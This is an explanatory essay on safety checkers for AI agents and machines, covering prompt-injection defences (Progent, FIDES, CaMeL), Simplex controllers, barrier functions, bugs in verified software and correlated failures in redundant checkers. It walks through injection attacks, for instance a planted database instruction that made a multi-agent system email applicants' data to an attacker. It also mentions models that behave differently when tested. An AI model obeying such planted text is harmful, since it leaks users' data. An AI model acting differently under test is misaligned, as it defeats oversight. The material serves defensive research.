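These results don't test the guarantee, because the experimenters approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. They mainly show that the model writes sensible policies. The first policy, with no later changes, brought attack success on AgentDojo down to 2.5%, and human review brought it to 0%. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so reviewing them would take little work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax its constraints. The solver guards against this only if someone reads the expansions before approving them.

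Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls. The rule for Slack fixes the recipient but not the message, so the attacker's text can still end up in the summary.

### Tracking where data came from

A permission rule checks a call's arguments but not where they came from. The payment agent might take the amount from the company's stored invoice or from a stranger's email, and the call would look the same. Information-flow control labels data and keeps the labels attached as the system copies and combines it.

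*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cleo may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. Before each consequential action, such as sending an email to an outside address, a fixed program checks the labels against a policy.

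Applied naively, this would block consequential actions for the rest of the task once the agent read one email from a stranger, because everything in the model's context would then count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can then have a tool save or forward the contents without receiving them. When the task depends on what the email says, a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker who takes over the second model can make it give the wrong answer but can't pass a new instruction through that format.

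With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues also measured what the variables contribute. With the policies in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the policies switched off, the added complexity lowered completion by 6.3%, and practical attacks succeeded again.

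FIDES uses label tracking, which Costa and colleagues say can enforce a combination of safety and explicit secrecy. This covers data copied or computed from a secret, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of one action over another. FIDES therefore does not enforce the full requirement that a secret must not influence the output.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, settles the agent's plan before any untrusted data arrives. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

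1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program that carries out the request.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the results of tool calls in variables that the privileged model never reads.
3. Where the program needs to extract or summarise something, a quarantined model without tools does so.
4. The interpreter tracks which data each value depends on and checks the security policy before every tool call.

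A hidden instruction can therefore affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. An attacker can still do harm within the plan, for instance by changing the address to which the program sends a file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the check before each call is meant to block such flows.

Agents complete fewer tasks when they have to fix their plans early. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to each agent in a system where one agent delegates industrial maintenance tasks to four others. Across 112 tasks and five models, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add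 that step because it has to follow its program.

The interpreter also misses some information flows. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the flag stays at "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit Garby and colleagues with this observation and acknowledge that their own extension of CaMeL inherits the problem.

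### When one agent instructs another

Securing each agent in this way doesn't secure a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends notifications. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the text as untrusted and followed their plans. But the orchestrator's plan was to send the notification agent a message that said "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction as part of the request and wrote a program that also emailed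 the applicants' data to the attacker.

Each agent had followed the rule that untrusted data must not change its plan, but the system as a whole had broken it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents that has a tool returning untrusted data and lets users ask an agent to pass one tool's results to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so that output can travel only in the variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model does not read.

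On a version of AgentDojo adapted to groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence than the proof, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

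### Machines that cannot simply stop

The payment gate can always block a transfer without breaking the limit, because the money stays where it is. A car at speed keeps moving if the checker does nothing, and in half a second it gets several metres closer to whatever is ahead. A checker for a machine therefore needs a safe action of its own, and must take that action early enough for it to work.

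Lui Sha's Simplex architecture limits what a machine does over time by pairing two controllers. A controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, such as a neural network that drives a car, is backed up by a simple, verified one that might only brake. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge until the car approaches a state from which the simple one could no longer keep the car safe, then switches to the simple one.

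Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², and they begin to act 0.5 seconds after the safe controller takes over. In that half-second the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. The distance needed to stop from speed v at braking rate b is v²/(2b), which here is 400/10 = 40 m. The safe controller must therefore take over while the obstacle is at least 50 m away. If it takes over at 45 m, the car has only 35 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 35), or about 7 m/s.

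The monitor must also allow for the time between measurements. If it measures the distance twice a second, the car travels 10 m between readings. A reading of 59 m would be followed by one of 49 m, which is too late, so the monitor has to switch at any reading below 60 m, even if the car doesn't speed up.

The same formula gives a speed limit based on the sensors' range. If they reliably detect obstacles only within 30 m, the car must satisfy 0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 30, so it may drive no faster than 15 m/s.

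*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition. The system must start in a set of states where the safe controller always has an action that keeps the system in the set. If the monitor accepts only such actions, then by induction the system never leaves the set. For the car, the set contains every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time.

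### Shields and barrier functions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and its errors can cause harm. A shield permits only actions after which the system can still avoid disaster. Engineers can compute the shield in advance if they can describe the machine with a finite number of states.

For example, a toy robot drives towards a wall along a row of squares. Before each move, it can raise or lower its speed by one or leave it unchanged, and it then advances as many squares as its new speed. With no free squares in front of it and a speed of 2, it crashes whatever it does, because even after slowing down it must advance one square. The computation marks this state as unsafe. With two free squares and a speed of 3, slowing to 2 still takes the robot two squares forward, into the state just marked, so this state is also unsafe,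 although the crash is two moves away. The computation repeats this until it finds no new unsafe states. With three free squares and a speed of 3, the robot can still stop at the wall by slowing down on every move, so the shield allows this state but permits only slowing down.

Ray notes that shields depend on a program that can determine the state correctly and a finite model that describes the machine. The number of states soon becomes unmanageable as variables are added. Barrier functions use a formula instead of a list of states.

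A barrier function h assigns a number to each state and is zero or positive exactly on the states the designer wants to stay in. The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as h approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The positive constant α sets how fast the machine may approach the boundary. If the condition always holds, h never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt), so a machine that starts with h above zero never crosses the boundary.

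For the car, leave out the delay and let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/10. The distance shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at the acceleration u, so dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5). Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, the car's braking distance is 40 m. If α is 0.5 per second and the obstacle is 100 m away, h is 60 and the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 80 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 60 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². Whenever the learned controller's command exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes the limit. Unlike Simplex, which hands over control all at once, the filter corrects the learned controller a little at a time.

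### Letting the safety layer use a learned component

A cautious safety layer can make a machine nearly useless. Bansal and colleagues built on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which uses laser measurements and simple geometry to find obstacles that the car's neural network missed. The detector is guaranteed to find obstacles above a certain height, which increases with distance. But it has no information about lanes, so the system may brake hard for a car parked in the next lane.

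The neural network detects lanes, but designers normally keep such unverified outputs out of the safety layer. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use an unverified output if the function that produces it is independent of the function that the safety layer guards. Bansal and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow wherever one function depends on another, and call two functions independent if no path of arrows leads from either to the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent in this sense. The safety layer can't use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault in that function could make the network miss an obstacle and also disable the safety layer's check for it.

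In simulation, the experimenters made the network miss an obstacle next to the car's lane. The car finished 1 of 10 runs with Perception Simplex and 7 of 10 when the safety layer also used lane information. It didn't collide with anything in either case. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs without a safety layer and stopped every time with either one.

In a separate test, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planning software so that it could propose another route. The safety layer braked only if that route was also unsafe. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. All these results assume working sensors and stationary obstacles.

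Independence here refers to how information flows through the software, not to whether failures are statistically independent. Both detectors process the same camera and laser data, so the same fog or glare could mislead both. The safety layer might then detect an obstacle that the network missed but ignore it because it seems to be in another lane.

Bansal and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault causes a system failure on its own, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle causes one when nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault carries over into the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the chance of a system failure is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with the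 network alone. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and place it outside their guarantee. The real size of that risk depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which their tests could not measure because the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct.

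## What must be true for a checker's guarantee to hold?

The acceptance-set result has two conditions: the checker accepts nothing bad, and the system releases nothing without its approval. In a working system, those conditions rest on five assumptions:

1. The specification says what its writers meant.
2. Nothing bypasses the checker.
3. The data that the checker reads are true.
4. The checker's code works, and so does the platform it runs on.
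5. The world behaves as the checker's model of it says.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. When part of it fails, the checker still returns verdicts, and its output doesn't show which ones are wrong.

### How each assumption can fail

Suppose the company's payment gate has a daily limit of 10,000, a list of approved payees and a ledger of paid invoice numbers. The company wrote the rule "never pay the same invoice number twice" because it didn't want to pay twice for the same goods. A supplier who hears nothing about invoice 1047 sends it again as 1047-A, and the gate allows both payments because the numbers differ. The gate has followed its specification exactly, but the specification doesn't match what the company intended.

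The agent can bypass the gate in the course of ordinary work. The accounting software also lets the agent issue refunds, which reach the bank by a different route from payments. If the agent settles a dispute with a refund of 12,000, the gate never checks it.

False data can defeat the gate even if every payment goes through it. A fraudster posing as the supplier Birch gets a clerk to change Birch's account number on the approved list. The gate compares the next payment with the list, finds a match and lets the money go to the fraudster. A second safeguard that reads the same list would also approve the payment.

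The gate's code can also be wrong even when its written rules are right. Suppose it stores amounts in cents as 32-bit whole numbers, so the largest amount it can hold is 2,147,483,647 cents, or 21,474,836.47. The company has paid out 9,000 today, and the agent misreads an invoice and proposes to pay 21,474,000 to Acme, an approved payee. The sum doesn't fit, and on many systems it wraps around to about minus 21.47 million. That is below the limit of 10,000, so the gate allows the payment. The argument that the total can never exceed the limit relied on ordinary arithmetic, in which sums don't wrap around.

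Finally, the gate counts each payment once, which is correct only if the bank carries it out once. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the software that sends instructions to the bank may send the same one again. The bank then pays 4,000 twice, but the gate's total rises by only 4,000. The money leaving the account can therefore exceed the limit even though the total the gate has approved does not.

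### Where the bugs in verified software were

These payment failures are invented, but researchers have found similar ones in software with a machine-checked proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a proof that the servers follow a correct protocol for keeping those copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, running the systems while a test program duplicated network messages and interrupted disk writes, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

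| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A duplicated message makes a server overwrite new data with old |
| Specifications | 2 | A test asserts something that is always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages by a method that can lose them or duplicate them, as happened with the bank's repeated payment. In Verdi, a temporary error could stop a restarting server from opening its saved data. The server then ran as if no data had been saved and answered requests as if the earlier operations had never happened. A payment gate with that fault would restart with a total of zero and allow another 10,000. Another Verdi bug let a client put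 line breaks inside a request, so the server read one command as several. A checker that approved the request as a single command would have missed the others.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol errors. In four unverified systems that were widely used or comparable, they counted 12 protocol bugs reported in a single year. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Their explanation for finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is more persuasive than the counts. An error in verified code survives only if a flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single mistake in the unverified connecting layer is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet left the least code unverified, and they found no bugs in its connecting layer.

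*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) shows a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues built a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. Any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program.

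One of those compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. One made a program evaluate −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore generated instructions containing −44,432, when the lowest value allowed is −32,768. The next program in the chain caught the error and rejected them. The proof was correct for the processor in the model, which differed from the real one.

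The researchers found no such bugs in the stage that optimises code, though every other compiler they tested had some there. CompCert's developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no wrong code from the development version. Neither study can show that the verified parts are free of errors, but the faults found in both, after extensive searching, were outside the proofs.

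### A valid proof of the wrong statement

As with the Fermat proof, someone still has to judge whether a formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses what its author intended.

Suppose the company asks a model to prove in Lean that the gate never lets the account fall below zero. The model writes that b − a is at least 0 for every balance b and every payment a, and declares both to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is therefore true whatever the gate does, and the kernel accepts a short proof of it. With integers, the statement would be false without the condition that a is at most b, which is the condition the gate has to enforce.

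Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. A theorem about every payment that is both above 10,000 and below 5,000 is true whatever it claims, because no such payment exists. The list of axioms exposed the bogus proof by Trail of Bits, but it would look normal in either of these cases.

People make these mistakes too. In Chapar, a test program was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the post "Uploaded" could also see the photo that went with it. But the program checked that the post was not empty after it had already established that the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

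IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The software had code to discard duplicate requests, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines. The developers had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since they did not understand the correctness property to include the exactly-once requirement.

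The researchers generalized this experiment into a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the broken program still passes, the specification doesn't require the missing piece. The tool took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function they targeted, to find a change that disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicates and still passed. The same test would expose the faulty Lean statement, because the proof would succeed even for a gate that approved everything.

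They also tried to prove that the specification allowed unwanted behavior. They combined IronFleet's specification with one for a simple counter and proved that the counter could reach any value after a single operation. A company could similarly check whether its payment rules alone allow one approved invoice to empty the account. Neither method proves that a specification captures what was intended, because someone has to think of the right piece to disable or the right consequence to test. But they give readers something more concrete to examine than the formal text.

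### When the proof checker is at fault

The program that checks the proof also belongs to the trusted base. IronFleet's verifier was Dafny, which relied on a second verifier called Boogie, which in turn relied on a prover called Z3. The copy of Z3 supplied with IronFleet could not start because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. Dafny then printed one message giving the number of errors found in the program and another reporting that the prover had failed. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message, which reported no errors, so it approved every program, including one that asserted a falsehood, which it compiled into an executable.

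A separate bug appeared when a user interrupted the verifier. Boogie did not recognise the type of error that the interruption produced, and Dafny reported that the files had passed.

Both faults lay outside the code that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend designing verifiers to treat any ending other than an explicit success as a failure. They also recommend running the verifier on statements known to be false, on the machine where it will be used, to confirm that it rejects them. This test detected the faulty build tool.

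A second, separately written checker offers some protection against bugs in the first, and Anthropic used two for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But both checkers receive the same statement, so adding the second doesn't protect against an unfaithful one.

### Can proof reach the physical world?

The fifth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy for an AI system that controls a power station, though it hardly matters for a mathematical theorem, which makes no claim about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes stating this assumption explicitly. Its approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee holds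 relative to the world model, which has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave differently when it detects a test. They cite bridges as a precedent for making things safer through better theory. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade.

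Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that engineers who model bridges get estimates, not guarantees. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

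Guarantees are even harder to prove in biology. According to Dickson, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, starting from detailed measurements of that body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a complete proof about a DNA synthesiser, the buyer would still have to check whether the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

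A commenter on Dickson's post objected that advocates of formal verification had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee is far more feasible, because the machine can compare each order with a list of prohibited sequences. But the hard part is then writing the specification rather than modelling the world, since a dangerous sequence may not be on the list.

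Advocates also argue that a guarantee requires neither certainty nor precision. Martinez Suñe points out that the safety specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee, and it needs less complete measurements of the starting conditions than an exact model would.

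The braking car shows both the strength and the drawback of this reply. The earlier calculation assumed that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². On a slippery road where they slow it at only 2 m/s², a car that starts the safe manoeuvre 50 m from an obstacle hits it at about 15 m/s. If the model instead assumes braking of at least 2 m/s², the guarantee covers both roads. But with sensors that reach 30 m, this assumption lowers the car's top speed from 15 m/s to 10 m/s.

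Engineers can measure how badly brakes perform on ice, but nobody has a comparable bound on what readers will do with a chatbot's answer. A model that allows for any reader behavior would be sound, but a checker that relied on it would have to block every answer. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology, which he thinks would need something like a thousand years of progress. He welcomes formally verified software but does not think it can replace AI safety work.

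Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge. Operators could limit each guarantee to a short period and shut the system down unless it passed verification again. The critic in the same discussion likes monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring still seems useful, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests whether that model still fits. But as in Simplex, the system has to switch while the backup can still keep it safe. That is possible for a car, but there may be no safe state to return to after a laboratory has released a pathogen.

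Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the idea through a programme that Dalrymple led. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning side, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists that part as cancelled. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it was expanding the programme's mathematical toolkit instead. The programme originally targeted the control of physical systems, and its new target includes software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes the problem as a gap between how fast AI agents write software and how fast anyone can verify it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

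The change moves the work towards software and chips, which engineers can describe far more completely than a human body. It doesn't settle the dispute, because cancelling a planned organisation doesn't test any claim about world models. Dalrymple has also become less optimistic about timing. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage.

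### Errors that repeat

Rerunning a flawed deterministic checker doesn't help, because it repeats its errors as the Pentium did, but rerunning a language model can. If a language-model judge misses a particular bad payment 10% of the time, and repeated runs are independent, the chance that it misses the payment in all three of three runs is 0.1%. The payment gate would approve invoice 1047-A all three times, so a supplier who discovers the gap can use it every week until somebody closes it.

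The same property makes the gap easier to close. A programmer who has the input that caused an error can reproduce the error, change the code and rerun the input to check the fix. Yang and colleagues' method depends on this. If a compiler gave different translations at random, a disagreement between two compilers might be due to chance. One version of the compiler GCC consistently compiled a five-line test program as if 1 were greater than 255, at every optimisation setting, so its developers had a definite fault to look for. The developers of another compiler, LLVM, often fixed reported bugs within hours.

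Common bugs can hide rare ones, so one repair tends to lead to another. In Verdi, a server that fell about 200 requests behind the others crashed when it tried to catch up, because the message containing the missing requests was too large for its memory buffer. When the gap reached about 2,500 requests, the message was too large to send, and the sending server stopped responding to clients. After both problems were fixed, Fonseca and colleagues found that a gap of more than 500,000 requests made the sending server run out of a type of working memory. This last crash occurred in code generated from verified source, whose proof covered what the code computed but not how much memory it used.

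Some repeatable errors look random because they depend on something nobody recorded. IronFleet's build tool approved bad programs whenever the prover crashed, and the prover could crash because another program had used up the machine's memory. A developer who ran the verification again an hour later might see it work correctly. To reproduce such an error, engineers have to treat the state of the machine as part of the input. A test program by Fonseca and colleagues does this by deliberately producing operating-system errors. Together with their other tests, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

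## Why do separately built safeguards miss the same cases?

A flawed checker makes the same mistake every time it runs, but a checker written by somebody else might not make it. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis turned this idea into a method called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The system then runs all the versions on every input and uses the answer that most of them give.

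Engineers soon used a two-version form of the method in safety-critical equipment. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. Two layered payment safeguards rely on the same principle.

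Even when two teams work without influencing each other, their programs generally do not fail independently, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Much of the case for the method had rested on inferring independent failures from independent work.

### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Suppose the company gives contractors the same written rules and asks each of them to write a payment checker. Some bad payments are easy to catch, such as a transfer of ten times the invoiced amount. Others, such as a repeated invoice with a slightly altered number, would get past many of the checkers. The difficulty of a payment x, written θ(x), is the chance that a checker picked at random from all those the contractors might write would miss it.

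A randomly picked checker misses a randomly picked bad payment with probability E[θ], the average difficulty, where each payment counts according to how often it occurs. Now pick two checkers separately. For a particular payment x, each misses it with probability θ(x). If nothing else links the two programs, such as a supplier list that both of them read, they both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all bad payments gives

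P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. The product rule gives only E[θ]², so it leaves out the variance of the difficulty. That variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the payments that occur are equally difficult. Two separately built checkers therefore fail independently only in that case, and Eckhardt and Lee prove the same for any number of versions.

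Suppose that 90% of bad payments have a difficulty of 0.05 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.55. Out of 1,000 bad payments, the expected numbers are:

| Bad payments | Number | Missed by the first checker | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 55 | 30.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 32.5 |

Each checker misses 10%, and both miss the same 3.25%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. By the earlier formula, the miss correlation φ is 0.25. Hard payments are only a tenth of what the first checker receives but more than half of what it lets through, so the second checker receives a much harder set and misses 32.5% of it. This happens without any copied code, and the two programs need not contain the same bug.

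Adding more checkers helps less than the product rule predicts. Three checkers would all miss 1.7% of bad payments, compared with the predicted 0.1%, and four would all miss 0.9%, compared with 0.01%. Almost all the bad payments that get past three checkers are hard cases, so each additional checker stops only about 45% of those that remain.

A majority vote does worse, because most of the checkers miss a typical hard payment, and adding voters makes the wrong verdict more likely on those payments. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding versions always lowers the chance of failure, and in this example it doesn't. A vote of three misses 6.4% of bad payments, a vote of five 6.0% and a vote of seven 6.1%. With a very large number of voters, the miss rate approaches 10%, the same as for a single checker.

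These are averages over all the checkers the company might have received, and a particular pair could do better or worse. The variance is hard to measure because that would take many versions of the same program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the model as conceptual for this reason. The model shows that multiplying two checkers' miss rates gives, on average, too low a joint miss rate, but it doesn't give a designer the joint rate for two actual checkers.

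### Methods with different hard cases

The contractors in the example all used the same rules and similar methods. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the model to versions that people develop in deliberately different ways. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. For a fixed payment, both checkers miss with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging gives

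P(both miss) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if payments that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If the two methods are the same, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, however, a covariance can be negative.

Suppose method A examines the text of invoices and method B compares payments with the warehouse's delivery records. A may miss invoice 1047-A, but B finds only one delivery for two payments. B is more likely to miss bad invoices for consulting, which have no delivery records. Assume each method still misses 55% of the bad payments in its hardest tenth and 5% of the rest, but the hardest tenths don't overlap. Out of 1,000 bad payments, both methods miss 2 of the 800 that are easy for both, 2.75 of the 100 that are hard only for A, and 2.75 of the 100 that are hard only for B. The joint miss rate is 0.75%, which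 is lower than the 1% expected under independence.

This advantage disappears quickly if the hard cases overlap. If 10 of the 100 payments that are hard for A are also hard for B, the overlap expected by chance, the joint miss rate is back to 1%. If 50 are hard for both, the rate is 2%.

Failures also become independent again if every case is equally hard for one of the methods, however much difficulty varies for the other. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) applies this result to a nuclear reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can respond to an emergency. Only one channel contains software. Engineers could sort the emergencies into fewer than 20 types and estimate how often the hardware would fail on each, but they had only an overall failure probability for the software.

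Bishop and colleagues therefore calculated the worst case, in which the software's failures all fall on the types of emergency where the other channel is weakest. A company could do the same if it knew which payments are hard for B but knew only A's overall miss rate of 10%. At worst, A misses exactly the 100 payments that are hard for B. B misses 55 of those, so the joint miss rate can't exceed 5.5%. This bound is much higher than 1%, but it requires no assumption about which payments A misses. It still assumes that the two checkers fail independently among payments of the same type.

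More generally, a pair of checkers that mixes methods A and B is never worse than the average of a pair that uses only A and a pair that uses only B. This is because, for any payment, θAθB is at most the average of θA² and θB², with a difference of half the square of θA − θB. However, a designer who pairs a strong method with a weak one for variety may still get a worse result than with two checkers of the stronger kind.

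### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor. To do this, it checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

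The students worked from a specification that researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment. They were told not to discuss the project, and the experimenters answered their questions by email so that nobody would pick up extra information in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters accepted it. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

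Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the reference. They estimated that the million inputs represented about 20 years of use, if the radar met an unusual event every ten minutes.

The individual programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, or just under 1%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. They actually did so on 1,255, more than 100 standard deviations above the expected number. The gap is even wider for larger groups:

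| Programs failing on the same input | Expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | about 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | less than 1 | 704 |

On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

The experimenters found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programmers had to use a comparison function that ignored very small differences. The cosines of 0.1° and 0.2° are about 0.9999985 and 0.9999939, so a program can treat them as equal even though one angle is twice the other. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer also forgot one of the two ways they can. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the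 first also failed.

But programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs that had it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found that some programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are hard and programs may get them wrong for different reasons. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

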